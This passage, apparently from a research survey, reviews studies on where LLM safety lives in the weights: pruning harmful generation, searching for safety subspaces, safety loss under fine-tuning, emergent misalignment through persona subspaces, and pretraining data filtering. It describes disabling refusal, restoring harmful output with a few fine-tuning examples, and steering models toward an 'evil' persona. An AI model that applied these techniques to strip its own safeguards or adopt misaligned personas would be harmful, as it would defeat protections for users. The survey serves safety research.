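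Deleting the weights was less effective under some other conditions. After fine-tuning on harmless instructions, Qwen 2.5 32B had a harmfulness score of 0.153 with the weights deleted and 0.224 with them intact. When a long prompt contained hundreds of examples of compliance, Llama scored 0.239 with the weights deleted and 0.425 with them intact. In most other tests, the deletion reduced harmfulness by at least three-quarters.

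The reduction in harm depended on which weights were deleted, not just how many. Deleting the same number of random weights of similar size from each part of the network had practically no effect on harmful answers or general ability. Deleting the weights ranked just below the chosen ones reduced harm, but by less.

Orgad and colleagues also applied the procedure to trivia answers. Trivia accuracy and harmful output fell together, so the method can't isolate every ability. But trivia is especially hard to isolate because it draws on knowledge of every subject. A narrower control, such as writing recipes, would better test whether harmful answers are unusually easy to isolate.

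The same weights also seem to contribute to many kinds of harmful output. Orgad and colleagues chose weights using examples from only one category of harm, such as malware, excluding any that also belonged to the category they would test. Deleting those weights still substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and other harmful content. Weights chosen for different harms overlapped much more with each other than with weights chosen for trivia.

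Although these weights are few, they are spread through the network. Deleting the weights relevant to refusal in five to seven consecutive layers worked as well as deleting them in every layer, whereas no band covering a quarter of the layers was enough for harmful answers, and in the two Qwen models even half the layers were not enough. However, the refusal experiment used the 2024 method, which deletes about 2,600 times as many weights, so a few layers may have been enough partly because each lost many more weights.

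### What survived, and the side effects

A model may need certain weights to write harmful answers even if its harmful knowledge is stored elsewhere. Orgad and colleagues found that fine-tuning the pruned models on just 30 harmful examples restored much of their harmful output. Thirty examples are far too few to teach a model several fields of crime, so most of the knowledge must have survived the pruning. The recovery was incomplete, though. Some answers had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful guide but no usable content, and a second model rated the pruned models' answers as less useful to a criminal than those of unpruned models with the same fine-tuning.

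The pruned models could still recognise and explain harm, but they often refused to explain it. Qwen 2.5 14B declined 99% of requests to explain why something was harmful, up from 1% before pruning. When Orgad and colleagues bypassed these refusals, its explanations scored 3.9 out of 5, down from 5.0. Llama still identified practically every harmful request, but it also labelled 32% of harmless ones harmful, up from 2%, so pruning had somewhat damaged its understanding of harm.

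Standard benchmarks missed another side effect. Orgad and colleagues asked the models harmless questions about money, a subject on which models learn to refuse some requests, such as those about insider trading. Llama's refusals rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models kept answering, but the 14-billion-parameter version began 73% of its answers with an apology and the 32-billion-parameter version began 46% that way, although neither had done so before.

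These results suggest that the deleted weights help a model answer both harmful and legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. Extra refusals can't fully explain the drop in harmful answers, because harmfulness also stayed low in tests with refusal disabled.

### Comparing base and aligned models

Orgad and colleagues argue that alignment "compresses" harmful generation, meaning that it makes the weights behind harmful answers easier to separate from those behind everything else. They tested this by pruning base and aligned versions of the same models. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness they achieved without losing more than five percentage points of trivia accuracy. All the models continued from a compliant opening, and for the last column they also disabled refusal.

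| Model | Base | Aligned | Aligned, refusal disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 93.5% | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.4% | 94.0% | 90.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 18.3% | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 70.4% | 99.1% | 72.8% |

The Llama results fit the argument well. The Qwen base models were almost as separable as their aligned versions, which Orgad and colleagues attribute to alignment-related text in the pretraining data. Even before pruning, these base models refused or added warnings in 40 to 48% of their answers. The instruct version of Mistral had no explicit safety training, and its improvement over the base model disappeared once refusal was disabled.

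For OLMo, the result depends on how much accuracy loss is allowed. With refusal disabled and a five-point loss allowed, the reduction is only slightly larger in the aligned model than in the base model. With a ten-point loss allowed, it is 95.6% in the aligned model and 77.6% in the base model. The intermediate checkpoints suggest that most of the change came after SFT. At the ten-point limit with refusal disabled, the reduction was 38.5% after SFT and 94.1% after DPO. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that controlled training runs would be needed to establish that DPO caused this.

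The comparison also puts base models at a disadvantage. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Orgad and colleagues started each of these models' harmful examples with ten tokens from the aligned model's answer. If the base models then wrote poorer examples, the scores would have picked out the wrong weights more often, and harmful generation would have looked less separable in these models than it was.

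The scores before pruning are better evidence of how much harmful ability remained after alignment. Given a compliant opening, the Llama base model scored 0.66 for harmfulness and the aligned model 0.58. With refusal disabled as well, the aligned model scored 0.79. Whatever alignment did to the arrangement of the weights, the aligned model could still write harmful answers about as well as the base model, at least as measured by this classifier.

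### Searching for a safety subspace

The weights that make a model safe might be separable too. If safety occupied its own subspace of weight space, developers could protect that subspace and fine-tune the rest of the model freely. Some defences depend on this idea. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), for example, describes freezing the components that encode safety and training only those that seem irrelevant to it.

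Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested the idea on base and aligned versions of five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, from the Llama and Qwen families. Their main experiment had four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get the alignment update.
2. Find the singular directions of each matrix in the update, and select those along which alignment changed the weights most.
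3. Fine-tune the aligned model on a new task, and split this later update into a part along the selected directions and a remainder.
4. Add only one of the two parts to the aligned model, and test the result.

Suppose the alignment update is a matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Its top output direction is (1, 0). If a later update has rows (2, 1) and (4, 3), its part along that direction is the first row. The squared entries sum to 5 in the first row and 30 in the whole matrix, so the top direction accounts for a sixth of the later update's sum of squares.

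Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers. They measured usefulness as accuracy on school mathematics and had another model rate harmfulness from 1 to 5. As controls, they replaced the top directions with random ones, drawn from either the alignment update or a random matrix. If the top directions were specific to safety, keeping them should have strengthened the effect of the harmful training much more than that of the mathematics training.

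In Llama 3.2 1B, they strengthened both:

| Part of the later update that was kept | Accuracy after mathematics training | Harmfulness after harmful training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.13 | 2.80 |
| A random quarter of the directions | 0.16–0.17 | 3.05–3.11 |
| The top quarter of the directions | 0.21 | 3.29 |
| All of it | 0.36 | 4.07 |

The top quarter of directions produced 35% of the full gain in accuracy and 39% of the full rise in harmfulness, compared with 13 to 17% for accuracy and 20 to 24% for harmfulness from a random quarter. The top directions didn't hold a larger share of either update than random directions did, so changes along them had more effect on behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions serve learning in general.

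The two effects are less evenly matched in the larger models. In Llama 2 7B, the top quarter produced 36% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 10% for a random quarter, but for mathematics the shares were closer, at 40% and 30%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the top quarter produced about twice as much of the harm as a random quarter but no more of the gain in mathematics. The top directions may therefore be somewhat more relevant to harm than the paper's conclusion suggests, although the mathematics scores in these two models rose by only 0.10 and 0.07 in total, so rounding alone could affect the comparison.

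Ponkshe and colleagues next tried to filter out harm by fine-tuning the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, then removing the part of the update along the top alignment directions. This reduced both harmfulness and usefulness. Compared with removing random directions, it reduced usefulness faster and harmfulness at a similar rate, so the filter had no advantage. The paper's tables for this experiment are labelled as if the top directions had been kept, and their scores rise where they should fall, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

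A third experiment looked for a safety subspace anywhere in the weights, not just among the top alignment directions. If alignment and harmful fine-tuning move safety in opposite directions, one might expect their updates to share a subspace that mathematics training doesn't use. Ponkshe and colleagues measured the projector overlap between the main directions of each pair of updates. All pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. The harmful and mathematics updates usually overlapped most, and the alignment and harmful updates never did in any layer of any model.

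Those two updates had the same starting model and similar training settings, which could account for some of their overlap. But when Ponkshe and colleagues replaced official alignment with their own SFT on safe answers, the safety update overlapped most with the mathematics update, which had a different starting model, so the same explanation can't apply.

The results were similar with DPO as the safety training for Llama 3.2 1B, and with the filter restricted to single layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. In two Qwen models, general knowledge scores and refusals of harmless prompts barely changed, so neither a loss of ability nor extra caution explains the findings.

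### Overlapping activations and accurate probes

Ponkshe and colleagues also compared activations. They recorded the final representation for 5,000 mathematics problems and for 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets, then measured how much the sets' main directions overlapped. The harmful sets sometimes overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with each other. The paper concludes that safety is "not linearly separable" in language models.

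Two sets of representations can overlap in their main directions and still be linearly separable, so this overlap is compatible with the probes of Cao and colleagues, which separated harmful and harmless requests almost perfectly. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) also reports that prompts from different domains are linearly separable, especially in deeper layers.

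Suppose four harmless and four harmful requests have these invented representations:

| | Representations | Centre | Main direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | (3, 0.2), (3, −0.2), (−3, 0.2), (−3, −0.2) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Harmful | (3, 1.2), (3, 0.8), (−3, 1.2), (−3, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

The two clouds have the same shape. Both vary mostly along the first number, so the overlap between their main directions is 1, the highest possible. Yet a probe that checks whether the second number is above 0.5 classifies every point correctly, because it uses the difference between the clouds' centres. The overlap measure uses the spread around each centre.

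Two clouds can also have perpendicular main directions, and so an overlap of 0, even though no straight line separates them. This happens if one cloud consists of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the other of (0, 1) and (0, −1), because the clouds cross like the arms of a plus sign.

The example assumes that the researchers subtract each cloud's centre before looking for its main direction. Ponkshe and colleagues, however, describe stacking the raw activations and decomposing them, with no centring step. The main directions then also depend on where the clouds are. This could in principle reveal a difference between their centres, but a large component common to all representations can hide that difference.

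If we add a third number to the example and set it to 100 for every request, the uncentred main direction of the harmless cloud becomes (0, 0, 1), and that of the harmful cloud becomes very close to (0, 0.01, 1). The overlap is 0.9999, mostly because of the third number, which is unrelated to harm, but the second number still separates the clouds perfectly. Probes can therefore be accurate despite high overlap, whether or not the activations were centred.

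Researchers usually calculate harmfulness directions from the averages of the two groups, as Maruyama and Pace did in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) builds a safety subspace for models that screen content, and multiplies the difference between the two averages by five so that it dominates the main directions. This suggests that the difference does not always dominate on its own.

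The experiment on activations therefore doesn't show that harmful and harmless requests are inseparable. In an appendix, Ponkshe and colleagues make a narrower claim that fits the evidence better. They accept that changing a particular direction can control refusal in a given model, but doubt that any stable subspace encodes safety alone and can be edited without affecting usefulness.

### Whether both weight results can be true

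Orgad and colleagues separated harmful generation from general ability, while Ponkshe and colleagues couldn't separate safety from general ability. These results are compatible, partly because the studies looked for different things. The weights a model needs to write a harmful answer don't have to be the ones that alignment changed most.

A small set of weights also needn't form a small subspace. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has only 4,096 nonzero weights (0.02%), but all its singular values are equal, so it has no main direction. If the harmful-generation weights are scattered in this way, a search for main directions could easily miss them. Conversely, an update with a single direction can change every weight in a matrix.

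Orgad and colleagues also chose weights by their effect on harmful answers and explicitly spared those that mattered for harmless ones. Ponkshe and colleagues ranked directions by how much alignment had changed the weights, whatever the purpose of the change. Since alignment teaches much more than refusal, its largest changes may have little to do with safety. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found a mismatch of this kind in the activations, where the largest component of the change caused by SFT mostly involved incidental features, not the skills the training was meant to teach. The nearly constant singular values in the GRRR study also suggest that the size of a weight change is a poor guide to its function.

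Model size may also explain some of the difference. When Orgad and colleagues pruned Qwen 2.5 instruct models of four sizes, they couldn't separate harmful generation from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion they could, but the model lost significant general ability. The separation was clearest at 14 and 32 billion. Ponkshe and colleagues tested no model larger than 7 billion. The two studies agree on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, which both tested.

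The training method could also affect how separable safety is. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) found that safety training with LoRA produced updates almost perpendicular to the main directions of the model's existing weights, with similarities typically below 0.1. Training all the weights gave similarities above 0.4. Developers may therefore be able to make safety more separable than in the models Ponkshe and colleagues studied. But protecting safety during fine-tuning depends on how much the safety update overlaps with what the model learns later, and an update perpendicular to the existing weights can still have that overlap.

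Both studies also measured usefulness on tasks remote from harm. Ponkshe and colleagues used school mathematics, and Orgad and colleagues relied mainly on trivia to decide how much to prune. The financial questions were closer to the boundary between harmful and legitimate requests, and there the separation was much worse, at least in Llama. A better comparison would apply both methods to the same large model and test usefulness with legitimate questions about medicines, computer security and money. Researchers could fine-tune the model on mixed data, block changes either to the harmful-generation weights or along the top alignment directions, and check which restriction reduces harm with less damage to the answers to those questions.

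## What further fine-tuning brings back

If post-training leaves harmful abilities in place, a little more training might bring them back. Researchers test this by fine-tuning an aligned model on a small dataset and checking how its behaviour changes. A model that starts giving harmful answers may have recovered an old ability or learned a new one. This research goes back to 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that a handful of harmful examples, or even ordinary harmless data, could make aligned models comply with many more harmful requests.

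### How harmless training could weaken safety

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that harmless training can affect safety because an update can start out perpendicular to the safety directions in weight space and still drift into them. This is surprising because if safety depended on 1,000 directions in a model with a billion weights, a random update would have only about a millionth of its squared length along them.

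They measure safety by the probability that the model gives to good answers, such as refusals. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the loss of safety is about

½ Δθᵀ *F* Δθ

where *F*, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sharply the model's answers change along each direction in weight space. The theory has three conditions:

1. *F* is large along only a few directions, so safety depends mainly on those.
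2. The first fine-tuning step is nearly perpendicular to them.
3. The fine-tuning gradient turns towards them as the weights change, which the paper calls curvature coupling.

An invented model has two weights, *a* for the new task and *s* for safety, both starting at 0. Its fine-tuning loss is −*a* − *as*, and the damage to safety is 500*s*². The first training step changes only *a*. Once *a* is positive, raising *s* also lowers the fine-tuning loss, so training starts to raise *s* too. After a short training time *t*, *a* is about *t* and *s* is about *t*²/2, so the damage is about 125*t*⁴. Doubling the training time from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the damage from 0.0125 to 0.2, a factor of 16. Springer and colleagues conclude that, under their conditions, the damage to safety early in fine-tuning grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time.

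The derivation has a gap because its formula for the loss of safety is an approximation with an error that can be as large as *t*³. That is bigger than *t*⁴ when *t* is small, so the error can cancel the predicted damage. In the example, safety could depend on *s* − *a*²/2 instead of on *s* alone, making the loss 500(*s* − *a*²/2)². All three conditions would still hold at the starting point, but *s* would stay close to *a*²/2 during training, so safety would barely change. The safety direction would turn along with the weights. Springer and colleagues treat such turning as a minor correction, but in this example it matters as much as the drift.

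The law is also an odd fit for sudden collapse, which they say it explains. If an update overlaps with the safety directions from the start, the damage grows with *t*², which is faster than *t*⁴ at first. They cite an experiment in which refusal dropped sharply within five training steps, but direct overlap could explain that drop at least as well. The theory also assumes that the aligned model already gives exactly the right probability to every answer, and that training follows the gradient smoothly rather than in discrete steps.

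The paper's experiments test parts of the theory other than the fourth-power law. To check the first condition, Springer and colleagues estimated *F* from 100 safe answers, after projecting the gradients for each weight matrix down to 4,096 dimensions. A few directions dominated, as predicted. But a matrix built from 100 gradients can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so the method guarantees some of this concentration.

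They also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets and measured how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, datasets of harmful answers or bad advice mostly produced more overlap than ordinary data. With LoRA, overlap had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model much more harmful, though it doesn't always. After LoRA training on 100 school mathematics problems, Qwen's harmfulness rating rose from 1.24 to 3.63 on a five-point scale, while Llama's went from 1.11 to 1.10.

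*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) instead reports that alignment makes the model less sharply sensitive along safety-related directions, and that harmless fine-tuning then concentrates the sensitivity in late feedforward layers. On this account, the model still represents what is unsafe, but that representation no longer leads to refusal. This agrees with Cao and colleagues, who used probes and found harmfulness still readable in 138 fine-tuned models.

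### Protecting the refusal directions

If fine-tuning weakens safety by disturbing the representations behind refusal, protecting those representations should keep the model safe. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tested this with a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and learns small edits to its representations. They identified several refusal directions in the aligned model, then added a penalty proportional to the squared length of each edit's component along those directions. With the invented refusal direction (2, 1) from the first section, an edit of (1, −2) is perpendicular and adds no penalty. An edit of (−2, −1) lies entirely along the direction, so its penalty is proportional to its full squared length, 5.

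The table compares this method with ordinary LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled, given as a range across three benchmarks. Accuracy is measured on school mathematics in the first row and on the training task in the other rows.

| Training data | Attack success, LoRA | Attack success, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
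| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 harmful examples | 69–75% | 0.9–2.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% |
| School mathematics | 34–39% | 3.5–5.0% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 33–38% | 4.0–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 35–40% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

Accuracy was about two points lower with RefusalGuard after harmless training and nine points lower after harmful training. Results were similar in Gemma 2 9B, where training on ten harmful examples raised attack success to 68–74% with LoRA but to at most 3% with RefusalGuard.

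LoRA and RefusalGuard differ in more than the penalty, so the fairest comparison is between RefusalGuard with and without it. In Llama, attack success was 7% before fine-tuning. Afterwards it was 41% with no penalty, 12% with a moderate one and 7% with the strongest. Average task performance was 0.781 with no penalty, 0.772 with the moderate one and 0.749 with the strongest. The penalty clearly reduces attack success, but it may do so partly by limiting how much the model can learn. Asif and Amiri varied the penalty's strength, the layer and the number of protected directions. Penalising an equal number of random directions would show whether it matters that the protected directions are the refusal directions.

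RefusalGuard can help a developer customise a model without weakening its safeguards. It does not protect against someone who has the model's weights and wants harmful answers, because that person can fine-tune it without the penalty.

### Recovery or fast learning

Ten harmful examples are too few to teach a model the answers to hundreds of different requests, and so are the thirty that restored harmful behavior in the pruned models of Orgad and colleagues. Any useful content in the answers must have come mostly from earlier training.

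This doesn't establish that the model had stored the harmful content itself. A model that has read business letters, advertisements and articles about banking might learn to write scam emails from ten examples, even if it had never seen one before. A more capable model would probably need fewer examples. Fast recovery could therefore become more common as models improve, even if their pretraining data contained no more harmful text. The elasticity experiments have the same ambiguity.

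To tell whether fine-tuning brings back knowledge from pretraining, researchers would need to check whether the answers are correct, which attack success rates don't reliably measure. They would also need to use the same examples to fine-tune an equally capable model whose pretraining data left out the subject.

### Misbehaviour that the training data did not contain

Sometimes narrow training produces behaviour that wasn't in the examples. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned an aligned model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. When the training prompts said that the insecure code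 was for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it.

The leading explanation is that a model learns to imitate many personas in pretraining, and post-training makes a helpful Assistant the default. Someone who secretly supplies insecure code is probably malicious in other ways, so training the Assistant to do this shifts the model towards a malicious persona, who also gives bad financial advice and admires dictators. Writing the same code to teach security doesn't suggest malice, so training on it should not cause the same shift.

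Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether such a structure exists before any harmful fine-tuning. The study used Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct and four domains, including code and sports, and extracted a persona subspace as follows:

1. Have the model write answers under a neutral prompt.
2. Feed each answer back to the model twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes the same speaker as careful.
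3. Subtract the two sets of representations, and keep the four main directions of difference in each domain.

The answer was worded identically both times, so the difference reflects who the model was told is speaking. Subspaces from different domains overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random subspaces. Most of the shared structure also lay outside the directions for writing style.

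Nadaf then fixed this subspace and used it in two experiments. In the first, removing it from the model's representations throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace left the share at 27.5%. In the second, he added the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning. As he added it more strongly, the misaligned share rose from 0 to 45.4%, and at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

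The second result is strong evidence that the original model already had a structure capable of producing broad misalignment. The first result is harder to interpret, because the model also no longer learned the narrow bad behaviour it was trained on. Its score for that behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Removing the subspace may have prevented the model from representing any bad character, or just from learning the task. The random control is also weak. A few random directions out of 5,120 account for around 0.1% of a typical representation's squared length, so removing them was unlikely to matter. Nadaf acknowledges that a fairer control would remove directions the model uses as heavily as the removed subspace.

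The subspace is also not the only route to misaligned answers. Removing it from the fine-tuned model during generation eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Editing it out of the weights did even less. The edited model became misaligned at the same injected dose as before, and about 97% of the structure re-formed in the space the edit was supposed to clear, so the edit at most suppressed the behaviour.

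Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs also failed to reproduce the original contrast between insecure and educational code. The share of misaligned answers was 1.8 to 5.2% after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The expected difference appeared only in a more sensitive measure, how much the first training step changed the probabilities of misaligned answers.

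### Where the personas come from

Nadaf extracted the subspace from an instruct model, so it could have come from either pretraining or post-training. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found evidence for pretraining in the public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, they asked checkpoints to continue stories about a character who was either harmful or harmless, then took the difference between the average representations for the two kinds of story. An "evil" direction appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Adding it to the finished instruct model made its answers more evil.

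Directions from early in pretraining had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end, which is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions but still means they changed considerably. Post-training reduced the directions' effect, mostly during DPO, but didn't eliminate it. This is good evidence that an aligned model inherits a usable representation of bad character, but it doesn't show that Nadaf's subspace in Qwen has the same origin.

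In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the representations for each role. The main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and analyst, and the default Assistant was close to the reviewer and analyst end. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average for the Assistant minus the average for the other roles. Steering a model away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on another character, and emotional conversations could also move it away from the Assistant.

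When the Gemma base model processed role-playing answers written by the instruct model, its main directions of variation were nearly identical to the instruct model's. The base model therefore distinguishes between these characters in much the same way when given the same text. Since the instruct model wrote that text, the result doesn't show that the base model would produce the same range of characters. But steering base models towards the Assistant end of the axis favoured helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Post-training seems to have built the Assistant partly from characters already represented in the pretrained model.

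In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to trace bad personas back to particular kinds of text. They fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active after this training than after training on good advice. They then selected 126 features whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment and amplified each one in a well-behaved model. Twenty-five of them caused misalignment.

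The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to attempts to turn an assistant into an "evil" version of itself. At the best steering strength, 62% of answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. This figure is an outlier, as the best features in the other models reached 35%, 25% and 16%. Still, randomly chosen features almost never had any effect, and turning down some of the harmful features brought misaligned models back to giving misaligned answers near 1% of the time.

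To find related text, Vetter and colleagues ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each feature. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic political writing. The models' own pretraining data isn't public, so these documents came from an open collection that probably resembles it. The text that activates a feature also may not be the text that created it, and an "evil assistant" feature could come in large part from post-training.

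Fine-tuning on the human-written documents, tidied and paired with suitable prompts, never raised misalignment above 4.6% and often made the answers incoherent. When another model turned the same material into new questions and answers, misalignment in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%. Questions and answers based on random documents produced 4.0%. The subject matter therefore contributed, but so did the format or the machine-written style. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the Assistant's role, and that short dialogues do this more efficiently than web pages. Their experiments don't rule out that dialogues are simply easier for an instruct model to learn from.

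### Other explanations for emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning might also damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct. Costa and Vicente (2026) call this persona-model collapse. They asked models to answer a moral questionnaire as each of 100 characters, repeating every question ten times. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings 19% of the time. That share rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Across four model families, repeated answers by the same character also became less consistent, especially after training on insecure code. Accuracy on a general knowledge test didn't fall detectably, so a broad loss of ability is unlikely to be the cause.

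Costa and Vicente also counted how many directions carried most of the variation between 1,000 characters in Qwen3-235B. The count is similar to effective rank and doesn't change if all the characters shift together towards evil. In the last layer, it was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model. This drop was seven percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code, but averaged over all layers, the difference was only half a percentage point. Each figure comes from a single training run.

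Costa and Vicente's results give some reason to doubt that collapse causes misalignment. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on secure code made its characters much more extreme and cut the consistency of their answers on a personality questionnaire by 57%. Yet the model's alignment score rose slightly, from 93.2 to 95.7 out of 100, while fine-tuning on insecure code lowered it to 67.7. A model can apparently lose much of its precision in playing characters and still behave well. Costa and Vicente don't claim that collapse fully explains misalignment, and they accept that a shift towards a bad character could happen at the same time.

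They propose fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its original questionnaire answers in character. If the model still became misaligned, and its characters stayed distinct on new questions, collapse wouldn't be necessary for misalignment. If it stayed aligned, the result would be harder to interpret, because the extra training might directly prevent the Assistant from changing. Another test would be to add Nadaf's subspace to an untouched model and give it the questionnaire. If the Assistant became malicious while a tour guide and a teacher kept their separate opinions, a shift in persona would be enough to cause misalignment without collapse.

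Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, explain emergent misalignment as ordinary generalisation rather than through personas, with the strongest effect on questions that resemble the training data. They measured how far each test question lay from the average of the harmful training data in the original model's representation space. The closer the question was, the more evil the answer after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They found no general misalignment direction that transferred between fine-tuned models. Nadaf, by contrast, found that three models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice had shifted in very similar directions, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random updates.

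These two findings come from different models and methods, so researchers would need to measure both distance and persona shift in the same fine-tuned models. The malicious and educational versions of the insecure-code dataset would be a useful test because they contain the same code and differ only in the implied motive. If test questions are about equally far from both datasets, distance alone predicts similar misalignment after training on either one, while the persona explanation predicts much more misalignment after the malicious version. Betley and colleagues found much more after the malicious version, but Nadaf's smaller model did not show this difference in its answers, so the test needs a model in which the original effect is strong.

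## Models whose harmful knowledge was removed or never learned

If a few fine-tuning examples bring back harmful content because the model learned it in pretraining, the same examples should have much less effect on a similar model that never learned it. Most fine-tuning experiments lack this comparison because it requires pretraining a second model from scratch. Since 2025, several groups have pretrained such models.

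### Leaving dangerous biology out of pretraining

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on data with and without text about dangerous biology. They measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The test comes with 24,453 documents on the same subjects, which they used to build a filter with two stages:

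1. A language model drew up a blocklist of key terms from those documents. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of the terms to need further checks, and stayed in.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on documents labelled by experts, read the rest and decided which ones to remove.

Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice.

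A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that scored each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge, reading and common sense showed no clear decline. But O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model only until it scored about 50% on the original test, so there wasn't much expertise for the filter to prevent.

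They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the WMDP-Bio documents to try to teach them the missing biology. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards in the comparison withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't raise their biology scores at all, whereas an aligned model can lose much of its safety after training on harmless data.

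The filtered models could still use dangerous information when the prompt supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to read and apply them. In this case, the models could produce the content only because the prompt already contained it.

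### Weaker and finer filters

Anthropic's filtering experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents that a classifier had flagged as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The drop was small because the unfiltered model scored little better than guessing, but it was a third of that model's margin over guessing. They found no significant loss of general ability, and left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

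They also found that a classifier can do well on test documents but filter poorly. Adding the classifier with the best score on synthetic examples to the one they eventually chose gave no benefit, and even slightly raised the model's score on the harmful questions. Researchers therefore have to test the model itself to find out whether filtering has kept harmful knowledge out of it.

Filtering whole documents can miss short passages in otherwise harmless text. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases quoted in English web pages. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the most effective version, they replaced each medical token with a blank marker and didn't train the model to predict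 it.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. For the largest model, it would need about 1/7,000 of the computation used to train the filtered model. When whole documents were filtered instead, it would need about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but filtering did little damage to other subjects apart from a slight loss in biology.

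Other researchers let the model learn the dangerous subject but confine that knowledge to weights they can later delete. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, let text labelled as biology update only a reserved set of weights, and set those weights to zero after training. Filtering doesn't remove documents that the classifier misses, but with this method even unlabelled text on the target subject mostly updated the reserved weights.

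A successor from July 2026 keeps the reserved parts and lets developers switch them on for trusted users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) report that one such model can approximate several models, each pretrained without a different dangerous subject. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, cautions that the evaluations measured only next-token prediction and that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

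### What an ignorant model can still recognise

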